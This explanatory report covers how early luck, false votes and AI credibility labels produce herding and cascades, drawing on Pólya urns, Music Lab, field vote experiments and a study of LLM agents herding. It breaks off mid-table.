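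Overtrust helps when each reader gets a separate AI verdict, though it is very harmful when everyone sees the same label. A reader who overtrusts her own verdict acts on it instead of copying the crowd, so her decision gives later readers new evidence. In a crowd where everyone overtrusted a strong AI, separate verdicts raised correction from 0 to about 97%.

These results depend heavily on the AIs making unrelated errors. Real AI systems learn from overlapping text and often search the same websites. If every AI accepts a forged document as real, giving readers ten AIs instead of one doesn't help. Similarly, Objection's five models could not make up for evidence that its investigator had missed.

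The other remedy is to call in an expert when readers are slow to agree. Readers tend to agree quickly with a weak label when it is right and take longer to settle when it is wrong. If each reader's own impression is right 70% of the time, the first reader will agree with a correct label 70% of the time and with a wrong one 30% of the time, and that agreement is enough to settle the crowd. If the AI is 60% accurate and the first reader disagrees with it, the chance that the AI is wrong rises from 40% to 61%, so checking that story is a better use of an expert's time than checking one picked at random.

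In the simulations, this approach preserved all the correct labels of a weak AI and corrected about 70% of its errors. But it fails when readers trust the AI too much, because the crowd then agrees at once and the platform doesn't call the expert. In the mixed crowd with the 85% accurate AI, the platform called the expert in only 13% of simulated cases, and the share of AI errors corrected rose only from 19% to 31%. The simulations also assume that the expert is always right.

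### When attention follows earlier attention

A cascade concerns what people believe about one item, whereas attention is something people compete for. The usual model of this competition is the Pólya urn, which the mathematician George Pólya helped to develop in the 1920s. The urn starts with one blue ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats the process.

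In this model, each ball is a recommendation. Joan Pryce, the invented energy writer, and an equally good rival start with one each. Each new reader picks a past recommendation at random, reads the recommended writer and adds another recommendation for that writer. Pryce's chance of getting the next reader always equals her current share of the recommendations, so on average her share doesn't change. But in any single run her share settles toward a final value, and before the first reader arrives, that value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

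If Pryce wins the first draw, she holds two of the three balls, and her expected final share is two-thirds. One reader's random choice has given her a 75% chance of finishing ahead of her rival and a 19% chance of finishing with more than 90% of the readers. Each later draw matters less because it is a smaller fraction of the total. If both writers had started with ten recommendations each, winning the first draw would have raised Pryce's expected share only from 50% to about 52%. Luck therefore affects people with short records most.

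*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses urns to model software that decides where to send police. Each ball is a recorded crime, and each draw sends an officer to one of two areas. Officers record crimes only in the area they visit, and those records determine where officers go next. If both areas have the same crime rate, the final split of patrols is random, as with Pryce and her rival. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the area with the 11% rate eventually gets all the patrols.

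The same thing happened in simulations with data from Oakland, California. Based on estimated rates of drug use in two areas, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it ended up with all the patrols when only crimes that officers found counted. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error, but Ensign and colleagues' formula still gives the busier area about 60% of patrols.

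If we replace areas with writers and crimes with errors, this urn describes a scorer that most often checks the writer with the most recorded errors. For two writers with error rates of 10% and 11%, nearly every recorded error would eventually belong to the second, though very slowly because the rates are so close. By a rough calculation from the urn's growth rates, the first writer would typically still have a few hundred thousand recorded errors when the second had a million.

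Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by discarding recorded crimes in proportion to how often officers visit each area. If officers go to one area 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the software discards 90% of the crimes they find in the first and 10% in the second. The records then settle at the true ratio of crime between the areas. A scorer could get a similar result by publishing errors per checked claim instead of total errors. Neither correction helps a person whom the scorer has stopped checking, because there are no new findings to adjust.

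### An illustration: hiding people after ten checks

As a hypothetical example, suppose a scorer tracks 1,000 writers, each of whom is right in exactly 70% of their claims. It checks ten randomly chosen claims by each writer and makes no mistakes. If five or fewer are right, the feed hides the writer. The scorer checks only writers whom readers can see.

By chance alone, about 150 of the 1,000 writers get five or fewer right. The scorer hides them, and since nobody checks them again, their scores never change. These writers are exactly as reliable as the other 850, so the scorer has wrongly and permanently hidden 15% of the writers, even though it never makes an error.

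Most of the damage happens at the first review. If the scorer then checks ten more claims by each visible writer and hides anyone with 10 or fewer correct out of 20, it hides only about 13 more writers. If it also checked ten more claims by each of the 150 hidden writers, about 115 of them would become visible again. With 50 claims checked per writer, only two or three of the original 1,000 would have half or fewer correct.

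Mistakes in a writer's favour, such as Pryce's lucky 100, don't last as long. A writer who is right only 40% of the time has a 17% chance of passing the first review, but at most a 6% chance of still having more than half their claims right after 50 claims. Anyone who looked only at the visible writers would conclude that the scorer worked well.

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) models the same trap in hiring. Its firms have no prejudice and hire whoever looks most productive, but they learn to interpret a group's qualifications only by hiring from it. If they start out underestimating a minority group, they hire only from the majority and never learn that they were wrong. No single firm has a reason to correct this, because it would bear the risk of an unfamiliar hire while later firms would get most of the benefit of what it learned. Editors who choose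 between freelancers by score would be in the same position.

### A scorer that learns from its own readers

All these models treat the AI's accuracy as fixed. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study an AI that keeps retraining on what people believe after they have listened to it. People start with independent impressions. In each round, they move towards a weighted average of the views around them and the AI's output, and the AI updates too:

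new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's current beliefs

The parameter ρ is between 0 and 1, and the AI updates quickly when ρ is low. Everyone eventually converges on one belief. Acemoglu and colleagues compare that belief with the plain average of the original impressions, which is the best answer available.

If the AI updates too quickly, essentially no way of weighting different people's views in its training reliably improves the final belief across the range of social networks considered. If it updates slowly enough, such weightings exist. Slow updating preserves more of the AI's first output, which draws on what people thought before they had influenced one another. When everyone gives the AI a weight of 20%, the equations imply that this first output determines two-thirds of the final belief if the AI keeps 90% of its old output in each round, but only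 18% if it keeps 10%. Slow updating is therefore valuable if the first sample of views was well balanced, but it preserves the bias if the sample wasn't.

A scorer that updated Pryce's score every day from what people were writing about her would be the fast kind. Much of that writing would come from people who had already seen her score, so the scorer would be counting its own earlier score as new evidence.

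Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single general AI with several specialised ones, each of which learns from people who know a particular topic and mainly influences that community. The specialised AIs improve learning in every setting they study, and replacing them with a general one makes beliefs worse on at least one topic. These results support using separate scorers for topics such as energy and medicine, provided that each scorer learns from people who know the subject.

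### When early errors wash out

Whether a model predicts that early errors will correct themselves often depends on what kind of news reaches the people making decisions. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes an employer who can try one of two workers at a time and starts with a slight preference for worker A. In some jobs, such as research, people mostly notice successes. If A goes a while without a discovery, the employer's opinion of A falls and B gets a turn, so two workers who start out almost equal have almost equal careers. In other jobs, people notice only failures. Each day without one raises the employer's opinion of A, and B never gets a chance unless A fails. Two almost equal workers can then end up with very different careers.

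Fact-checks are closer to the second kind, because they mostly reveal errors. A well-known writer with no recorded errors looks better every month, so editors have no reason to try someone new. If the scorer also recorded successes, such as scoops that rivals later confirmed or correct forecasts that few others made, editors would have reason to look elsewhere when an established writer's successes stopped.

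Strong private evidence also corrects errors. Bikhchandani and colleagues report a result by Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen that a crowd is sure to reach the truth eventually if and only if there is no limit to how strong a private impression can be. Someone who was in the room when a politician made the disputed remark will contradict any number of strangers, and any AI label that is less than certain. But such witnesses may be rare and correction may take a very long time, and if gathering evidence takes even a little money or effort, people eventually stop doing it.

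Outside corrections can work faster. A cascade among people rests on so little evidence that one public disclosure, no more accurate than a single reader's impression, can break it. A trusted AI label is harder to overturn. If readers whose own impressions are right 70% of the time believe that an AI is 95% accurate, they still follow its label after one or two contrary disclosures of the same quality as their impressions, and use their own judgment again only after the third.

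Even the possibility that the facts have changed can break a cascade. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, 100 people have made a choice, and there is then a 10% chance that the right answer is redrawn at random. The next person goes back to relying on their own impression, whether or not the answer has changed. An expiry date on a credibility score might have a similar effect, because it would remind readers that the person being scored may have improved. The drawback is some needless switching. In the example, the right answer changes 5% of the time, but the crowd's choice reverses a little over 9% of the time.

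Whether an early error fades or lasts depends on several assumptions, and the design of a scorer would settle many of them.

| Assumption | Early errors tend to fade if | Early errors tend to last if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets checked | The scorer keeps sampling low-rated people | It checks only people whom readers still see |
| How findings count | It allows for how often it looked | It adds up raw findings |
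| What kind of news arrives | Successes show up as well as failures | Only failures show up |
| Readers' own evidence | Some readers know much more than the scorer | Nobody's impression outweighs the score |
| How readers respond | They can give fine-grained ratings | They can only agree or disagree |
| Number of scorers | Several scorers make unrelated errors | One scorer reaches everyone, or all share the same errors |
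| What the scorer learns from | Evidence that its scores haven't shaped | Recent opinions of people who saw its scores |
| Whether people stay | They can wait for another check | They give up first |

The last row can cancel out the others. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) give an example in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* of a platform with 210 users and three creators. Two groups of 100 users each like Creator 1 best, a group of ten strongly prefers Creator 2, and nobody much likes Creator 3. If the platform shows each group its favourite, Creator 2 reaches under 5% of users. Creators in the example tend to leave if they reach less than 10% of users, so Creator 2 quits, and the value the small group gets from the platform falls from 0.9 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

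Guaranteeing every creator a minimum audience keeps Creator 2 but forces the platform to promote Creator 3 as well. Guaranteeing each creator an audience in proportion to their value to users keeps Creator 2 without this waste. But the proportional rule requires the platform to know how good each person is, so a person whose credibility the scorer has wrongly marked down would get a smaller guarantee because of the same mistake. A flat minimum wastes some attention on unreliable writers but doesn't depend on the score being right.

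Random rechecks avoid this difficulty, but can be slow. If the scorer in the illustration can make 1,000 checks a month and reserves 5% of them for the 150 hidden writers, giving each writer ten new checks would take 30 months, and about a quarter of the writers would still be hidden at the end. Doubling the reserve would halve the wait, but a freelancer like Pryce might not be able to get by for even 15 months without readers.

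## Artificial-market experiments on early advantage

The models in the previous section use assumed values for how strongly people follow one another, but researchers can measure this by running the same market several times. In this design, called parallel worlds, they give separate groups the same items, let each group see only its own members' choices, and compare the final rankings. If an item ranks first in one group and near the bottom in another, the difference is due to luck, because the items and the kind of audience were the same.

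### How Music Lab worked

The best-known example is Music Lab, a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran two experiments on the site between October 2004 and March 2005, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Most visitors came from another site popular with American teenagers. They chose which songs to play, rated each one from one to five stars, and could then download it for free.

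The researchers wanted songs that nobody had an opinion about yet, so they left out bands that had toured widely or had many visitors online. They also asked people how well they knew three small bands that weren't in the experiment and one band that didn't exist. About 15% claimed to have heard of the invented band, more than claimed to have heard of two of the three real ones.

One visitor in five saw only the names of the bands and songs. These independent visitors' downloads serve as the measure of each song's intrinsic appeal. Each of the others joined one of eight worlds of about 700 people and also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and visitors didn't know that other worlds existed.

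In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a three-column grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, so the download counts also determined which songs a visitor saw without scrolling.

### Inequality and luck

To measure inequality within a world, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. If mᵢ is song i's share of all downloads and S is the number of songs, then:

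G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S)

The result is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song has the entire share. With four songs, shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 0.25, and shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.45.

The researchers measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference between its download shares across all pairs of worlds (28 pairs for eight worlds). A song that gets 2%, 5% and 11% of the downloads in three worlds has gaps of 3, 9 and 6 points, so its unpredictability is 6 points. The market's unpredictability is the average over all songs. Two groups of 700 people would differ a little even if nobody influenced anyone, so the researchers split the independent visitors into random halves 1,000 times and used the typical gap between the halves as a baseline.

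Visible counts raised both inequality and unpredictability. The Gini coefficient was about 0.19 among independent visitors. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report that it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds with the grid and from 0.45 to 0.56 across the worlds with the list. They compare the difference between the two layouts to the difference in income inequality between France and Nigeria. Unpredictability was about 50% higher with the list than with the grid, although this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

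Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The ranks of songs with middling appeal were the least predictable. If credibility scores worked like download counts, luck would matter most for Joan Pryce, the invented energy writer, if many other writers were about as good as she is, and least if the others were far better or far worse.

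### What the counts changed

Visitors with the grid had about a 20% chance of playing the most popular song and about a 7% chance of playing one of average popularity. With the list, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%. At least half of the visitors played no more than one song, which means many heard only the top of the list.

A more encouraging result comes from Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), who reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*. They modelled each visit as two decisions, whether to try a song and whether to download it after hearing it. The counts of other people's choices influenced which songs listeners tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it.

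In a third experiment, which fits this account, Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 people who were older and more international than the first visitors, and placed them in an independent group and two worlds with the list layout. Participants played about twice as many songs each as the visitors in the second experiment (7.2 against 3.5 in the worlds with counts). Inequality was about the same, but unpredictability seemed to be lower. Salganik and Watts suspect that appealing songs were less likely to go unnoticed because people listened to more songs. This is weak evidence because there were only two worlds. If the result holds, readers who sample many writers would limit the effect of a bad early score more than readers who open one article.

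The third experiment also shows that appeal depends on the audience. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by the singer Dante, ranked in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of mostly young visitors. In the two worlds of older listeners, it ranked fifth and sixth.

### Turning the chart upside down

In Music Lab, every count was true and early leads arose by luck alone. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested false counts in a later version with 12,207 participants. They let the market run normally for a while, then inverted the counts in two worlds. The most popular song took the count of the least popular one and moved to the bottom of the list, the second most popular traded places with the second least popular, and so on through all 24 pairs. Participants then continued to choose songs from the inverted chart.

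The false ranking became at least partly true for most songs, because people downloaded the songs that looked popular. It did not come true for the market as a whole, in part because the very best songs recovered in the long run. The chart also became a worse guide to what people liked. Total downloads fell, plausibly because visitors tried the top songs, found them mediocre and left. The false ranking therefore harmed listeners as well as the bands it pushed down.

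The best song made an impressive but slow recovery. It had started the false period in last place, where visitors had to scroll to find it. In one of the two worlds, the later half of participants downloaded it 75 times and the worst song, which had started at the top, 74 times. That is practically a tie between the most and least popular of 48 songs. In the other world, the counts were 99 and 58.

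This experiment most closely resembles a wrong credibility score, because someone other than the audience chose which songs would start ahead. But recovery was easier than it would be with a fixed score, because each person who ignored the chart after the swap and downloaded a good song improved that song's position for the next visitor.

### Whether popularity drifts back

Van de Rijt argues that researchers have drawn conclusions that are too pessimistic from these experiments, because the influence in them was usually too weak to keep a worse option ahead.

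To test this on the original Music Lab data, van de Rijt split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half. The later half matched the independent visitors' ranking better than the earlier half did in 15 of the 16 worlds, whereas no improvement would be expected if luck had fixed the ranking. The table gives average rank correlations with the independent ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. It also gives the figure for random samples of the same size from the independent group, which falls short of 1 because a small sample of downloads is noisy.

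| Layout | Match in earlier half | Match in later half | Independent sample, earlier half | Independent sample, later half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| List | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

In the grid experiment, the distortion had almost disappeared by the later half. In the list experiment, about a third of it remained, so van de Rijt's conclusion that correction was "already close to completion" fits the grid better than the list. The one world that moved the wrong way was also in the list experiment. In both halves, a song that was unremarkable in the other worlds beat the song that was the favourite in all of them.

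Salganik and colleagues had concluded from the same data that more visitors would probably not have changed the results much, because inequality and unpredictability had levelled off. The two readings are compatible because unpredictability measures differences in the size of a song's success, and songs can finish in the same order in two worlds even if the leader is much further ahead in one of them. Van de Rijt accepts that counts exaggerate differences between songs, and denies only that they usually keep a worse song ahead of a better one. The exaggeration alone could still hurt a writer, since someone slightly less reliable than a rival might deserve slightly fewer readers but get a tenth as many.

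In the inversion experiment, the swap put the less appealing song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs. The false lead shrank in all 20, and in most of them the better song got more of the downloads that followed. This seems to conflict with the finding that most false rankings became true, but both can hold. A song can get most of the new downloads and still trail on a chart that keeps its false starting count, and it can do better than its rival but worse than it would have without the swap.

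Van de Rijt also reanalysed laboratory studies in which the question had a factually correct answer. In one, 20 or 40 people took turns guessing which of two urns a ball came from, after each had looked privately at one ball and seen a list of all earlier guesses. This setup nearly matches the cascade models, and participants earned money for correct guesses. Yet when about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of the next guesses were wrong, and when 64% were wrong, 57% of the next ones were. The share of wrong guesses fell because people trusted their own ball more than the theory predicts.

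The same is true of Solomon Asch's studies from the 1950s, in which actors gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Participants went along with a unanimous group 37% of the time, but 9% of the time when one person in the group gave the right answer. Any sequence of people in this situation would soon return to the right answer.

None of these experiments ran long enough to show a complete recovery, so van de Rijt ran a new one with 5,068 people recruited online. They answered seven questions with two options each, such as which of two wallpapers they preferred or which of two film stars would make the better president. One question was a visual puzzle with a right answer. For each question, van de Rijt gave the less popular option a false lead of 100 to 138 votes against seven to nine for the other. The first 100 people chose the option with the false lead about half the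 time, and the next 100 chose it somewhat less often. Later participants consistently preferred the other one, and all seven false leads disappeared.

A website can collect a few hundred choices quickly, but an editor may choose between freelancers only a few dozen times a year. A process that needs 200 independent decisions could therefore take longer than Pryce can wait.

### When people can't reach the other option

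Correction also requires that people see the better option. In a further condition of the same experiment, with 550 observations, van de Rijt linked each participant to two randomly chosen earlier ones. If those two had picked different options, the participant could choose between them, but if both had picked the same option, the software recorded it as the participant's choice. When the worse option started with a false 93% share, about 87% of people at the outset had no choice, and nearly all of them were assigned the worse option.

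The worse option locked in on two of the seven questions, the one about film stars in politics and one about environmental ideas. On these two, 54% and 55% of the people who could see both options chose the worse one. By the arithmetic of the design, its share x changes in proportion to:

x(1 − x)(2c − 1)

The fraction of people who pick the worse option when they can see both is c. If c is above one half, x climbs towards 100%. If c is below one half, x falls, but very slowly when x is close to 1 because of the factor x(1 − x). With x at 93% and c at 45%, the next participant's chance of ending up with the worse option is only 0.65 percentage points lower than that option's current share. If a filter never shows the low-rated option, this correction stops.

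A ranking is milder than a filter, but it can have much of the same effect. The size of that effect can't be determined from Music Lab, because a popular song in the list experiment had both a high download count and a good position, and either could have brought it listeners. Later experiments by Kristina Lerman and Tad Hogg placed items independently of their popularity and found that social influence affected popularity about half as much as position and content did.

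Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, tested whether a better ordering rule could remove some of the luck. They showed ten science stories to 1,621 people, each of whom read one story and could recommend it. The experiment had 16 worlds of about 100 people, four for each of these rules:

- a random order with no sign of how popular the stories were
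- an order by number of recommendations, with bars that showed each story's popularity
- an order by estimated quality, with the same bars
- an order by estimated quality, without the bars

Estimated quality was the number of recommendations divided by the number of people who had read the story. A story at the top gets more readers, and so more recommendations, even if readers like it no more than other stories. Dividing by readers corrects for this, much as counting errors per checked claim corrects for how often a writer's claims are checked.

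Popularity order gave the least predictable results. Quality order with visible bars was significantly more predictable. It was not detectably less predictable than the two rules without bars, but the experiment was too small to rule out a difference. Abeliuk and colleagues calculate that detecting gaps of the observed size would have required 16 worlds per rule for the comparison with random order and 50 for the comparison with quality order without bars.

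The design makes the quality rule look better than it is. The researchers estimated quality from readers in all 16 worlds together, so at any moment every quality-ranked world showed the stories in the same order. Worlds that share an order tend to agree with one another whether the order is good or bad. An AI scorer whose scores everyone sees would have the same effect. If it gave a reliable writer a low score, that writer might do badly in all eight parallel worlds, and unpredictability would be close to zero. Low unpredictability is therefore no evidence that a scorer is fair. The only way to test fairness is to compare the scorer's results with those of people who can't see the scores.

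### How a few early answers decided party lines

The design used with songs also works with political opinions. For *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019), Macy, Deri and colleagues recruited 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans for two experiments. In the first, 2,271 participants said whether they agreed with up to 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as banning cryptocurrencies or letting robots act as lawyers. In the second, participants played a game in which they predicted their party's position, and the results were very similar.

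Participants joined one of ten worlds. In eight of them, a statement appeared in blue if Democrats in that world had been more likely to agree with it so far, in red if Republicans had, and in purple if the two parties had been equally likely to agree. In the other two worlds, every statement was purple.

Colour made the parties disagree far more. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the shares of Democrats and Republicans who agreed with a statement differed by an average of 29 points with colour and about 10 points without it. But which party took which side depended on the world. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. In one world, most Democrats supported a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four others the reverse was true. For any two worlds, the chance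 that the parties had swapped sides on a given issue was 49%.

The first ten people to answer largely determined the outcome. The gap between the parties among those ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later, compared with only 0.18 in the two worlds without colour. Macy and colleagues also found that the influence did not fade during the experiment.

This appears to contradict van de Rijt's result, but differences between the two experiments could explain why. Macy and colleagues tested their statements in advance and chose ones on which the parties barely differed, so there was little intrinsic partisan difference for responses to return to. In van de Rijt's experiment, one option was always clearly, if not overwhelmingly, more popular among people who chose alone.

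The experiments also used different signals. Van de Rijt's participants saw the vote counts, so a false lead influenced them less as it shrank. In Macy and colleagues' experiment, a statement was equally blue whether Democrats were ahead by one point or by forty. Such a signal keeps its full strength until the other party takes the lead. Many credibility indicators work this way. A "likely false" label looks the same whether the AI is 55% or 95% sure, so readers can't give it less weight when the AI is less sure.

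The findings probably apply best to disputes where readers have no view of their own but care who is on which side. For example, if a new writer covers an obscure subject and the first few readers to comment are all from one party, others may assume the writer is on that party's side.

### Music Lab with language models

Software increasingly makes choices online, as when chatbots pick sources for their users or language models rank candidates and grade articles. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the Music Lab experiment with 168,480 AI agents in place of human visitors.

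The experiment used 13 language models, each with its own population of 12,960 agents. Each population was split into one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 worlds of 720 agents. Eight of the 16 worlds listed the songs in random order and showed the number of earlier recommendations beside each one (weak influence). The other eight showed the same counts but sorted the songs by them (strong influence). Each agent's prompt gave it an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. The agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. Its recommendations then changed the counts for the next agent.

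Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each world strayed from independent choice with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(i) is a song's share of recommendations in a world with counts and q(i) is its share in the independent world, then:

D = Σᵢ p(i) × ln(p(i) / q(i))

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times that of the original human visitors under weak influence, and about four times under strong influence. The underlying shifts in share are smaller than these multiples, because divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift. If two songs split the independent recommendations evenly, a move to 60–40 gives a divergence of 0.02, and a move to 80–20, which is three times as far, gives 0.19. Nine times the divergence therefore corresponds to roughly three times the shift.

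Early choices had an even clearer effect. For selected populations, the table shows how a song's share with counts visible correlates with its share among independent choosers, and how its share among the first 30 choosers in a world correlates with its share among all later choosers.

| Population | Match with independent choice, weak influence | Match with first 30, weak influence | Match with independent choice, strong influence | Match with first 30, strong influence |
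| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans (2004–05) | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

When the songs were listed in random order, people's later choices followed appeal much more closely than they followed the first 30 visitors' choices. Those early choices became the better predictor only when the counts also set the order of the list. For 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices were the better predictor even under weak influence. In the population of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, they almost completely determined the final chart, and the songs' appeal had little effect.

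Hashemi and colleagues then applied van de Rijt's test. Unlike the human worlds, the models' worlds moved in both directions, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. A longer run might still have shown correction.

More capable models herded less. The correlation between the models' ranking on an index of many benchmarks and their ranking by divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The weaker correlation is borderline statistically significant. Models that reason at length before answering also diverged much less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence. None of the 13 models is among the strongest in December 2026, so the best current ones may herd less than any of them. Hashemi and colleagues expect this for simple tasks, but they warn that harder tasks,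 and agents that can talk to or reward one another, might bring herding back. Lower susceptibility also didn't guarantee that a bad start would correct itself.

The comparison with humans is rough. The agents read lyrics written by another AI system and chose exactly four songs, while the human visitors listened to as many real songs as they liked. Nobody ran the new version with people, so the gap could come partly from the task. People who have heard a song can weigh their own strong impression against a count, but an agent that must pick four songs from titles like "Neon Garden" and "Broken Clock" has little else to go on, so following the count may be sensible. When the researchers let agents choose 12 songs instead of four, both divergence and unpredictability fell, although the main patterns remained.

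When the order was random, most models picked songs about equally from all parts of the list, but people strongly favoured the top. Some of the apparent human herding in the list experiment is thus a habit of starting at the top. Hashemi and colleagues therefore think the true gap between people and models under strong influence is probably larger than they reported.

Each population also consisted of copies of one model, which had similar tastes before any of them saw a count. The average Gini coefficient was 0.45 among independent agents and 0.19 among independent people. Whether a mixture of models, or of models and people, would herd as much is an open question. It matters for credibility scores if an AI scorer considers what other AI systems have already said about a writer, because a few early AI-written assessments could then have the same effect as the first 30 agents.

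### From songs to people

People know within minutes of playing a song whether they like it, and this private reaction pulled the better songs back up in Music Lab. But someone who finishes an article on grid capacity often still can't tell whether it is true. If Krumme and colleagues are right that people used download counts to decide what to try and their own judgment to decide what to keep, credibility scores could have more influence than download counts, because readers would also need the scores to judge what they had read.

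Later events can show whether a forecast of next winter's electricity prices was right, but they can't prove that "Life's Mystery" is a good ballad. Readers can also sometimes check factual claims for themselves. On the visual puzzle in van de Rijt's experiment, false initial counts made almost no lasting difference: 34% of people who saw them chose the wrong answer, against 31% of those who saw no counts. So herding around a writer's score should be weakest where readers can check the claims, and strongest where evidence is slow to arrive or expensive to get.

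Readers may also be unable to change a verdict, so the growth and correction seen in these experiments may not carry over. Separate experiments are needed to test how people respond to a verdict rather than a count.

Unlike the songs in Music Lab, a writer carries an early score into every later article. All songs in the experiment began with zero downloads, each visitor took part once, and every song stayed available to the end, so even an unpopular song could recover if visitors scrolled down to it.

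## Field experiments that alter ratings at random

Field experiments use websites that people already visit, where votes, money and standing matter to the users. Visitors to an artificial market, by contrast, have nothing at stake when they choose among unknown songs. Researchers make a small change, such as adding one vote, to randomly chosen comments or people and record what ordinary users do next. With enough comments or people, the boosted and unboosted groups are equally good on average, so any later gap between them comes from the boost.

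### One false vote on a news site

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran an experiment on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 comments one up-vote, one down-vote or no vote. According to Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway*, users viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them about 308,000 times, so only about three views in 100 led to a vote.

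A false up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up. If three viewers in 100 would have done so anyway, about four in 100 would do so after a false up-vote. Final scores rose by 25% on average, which is about half a vote because the mean score on the site was 1.9. The effect mattered more at the top, where comments with a false up-vote were 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, as Sinan Aral writes in *The Problem With Online Ratings* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

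False down-votes had no such lasting effect. They made viewers more likely to vote the comment down, but they increased up-votes even more, and the final scores were about the same as those of comments the researchers left alone. Aral interprets the extra up-votes as users correcting a score they thought undeserved.

Joan Pryce, the invented energy writer with an unlucky score of 60, may not benefit from this kind of correction. Users could read a comment in seconds and cancel the false vote with one click. Pryce's readers would have to check her claims, and they couldn't vote on her score.

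Falsely down-voted comments may also have recovered partly because the site's users tended to vote up. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, told MIT News that such a tendency would make the asymmetry between false up-votes and false down-votes easier to explain. Both kinds of false vote also drew more voters. If 80% of votes on a site are up-votes, five extra voters add, on average, four up-votes and one down-vote, a net gain of three, whichever way the false vote pointed. On a site where most votes were down-votes, the same extra attention would lower scores, reinforcing a false down-vote and offsetting a false up-vote. Fact-checking is closer to this, because published checks tend to focus on errors.

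Removing a false rating doesn't remove its effects. Aral points out that if a website deletes a fake review, the genuine reviews it influenced stay up. Similarly, if an operator corrected Pryce's score from 60 to 80, the editors who had turned her down would still have hired someone else.

### Changed votes or different voters

A false up-vote could raise a score by leading the same people to vote more favourably. It could also raise the score without changing how people rate, by attracting more voters or more cheerful ones.

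The researchers could separate the three because they saw the same users vote many times. Suppose a group of users usually votes up 60% of the time. If a false up-vote merely attracts more cheerful people, this group makes up a smaller share of the voters but still votes up 60% of the time. If the false vote influences the group, its rate rises to, say, 70%. The researchers found more voting overall and little sign that the false votes attracted a different type of person, but the proportion of up-votes within groups of users did change. Taylor's blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* concludes that changed opinion is at least one significant part of the effect.

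The experiment is strong evidence of herding but weaker evidence that people's private opinions changed. Someone may vote up a comment because others liked it and still think it mediocre.

The false up-votes raised scores in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or a category called "fun". Aral suspects that people herd more on subjective topics, which would fit van de Rijt's finding that false counts barely affected answers to a visual puzzle. But his explanation doesn't account for "fun", and it's hard to see why economics would be less subjective than business. Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford University, suggested emotional content as another possible explanation. The experiment didn't randomly assign topics, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

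The site's users also had friends and enemies, and a writer's friends were quicker both to follow a positive vote and to counter a negative one. Aalto University's *Sinan Aral* describes a similar asymmetry in restaurant reviews. Seeing a friend's favourable review led people to rate the restaurant higher, but a friend's bad review didn't have the same effect. For films, *Do I Follow My Friends or the Crowd?* found that users always moved towards their friends' ratings, but moved towards or away from strangers' ratings depending on how popular the film was. That study didn't assign ratings at random, so some of the agreement between friends may be shared taste. If friends do most of the correcting, a well-connected writer can recover from a bad score more easily than a newcomer.

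### The same test on Reddit

Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, moved the experiment to Reddit, where posts with higher scores (up-votes minus down-votes) appear higher on the page. From September 2013 to January 2014, a program picked the newest post on the site every two minutes and gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing. It cast the vote after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the researchers recorded the post's score and subtracted their own vote. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, added a parallel experiment on comments.

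| Experiment | Items | After a false up-vote | After a false down-vote |
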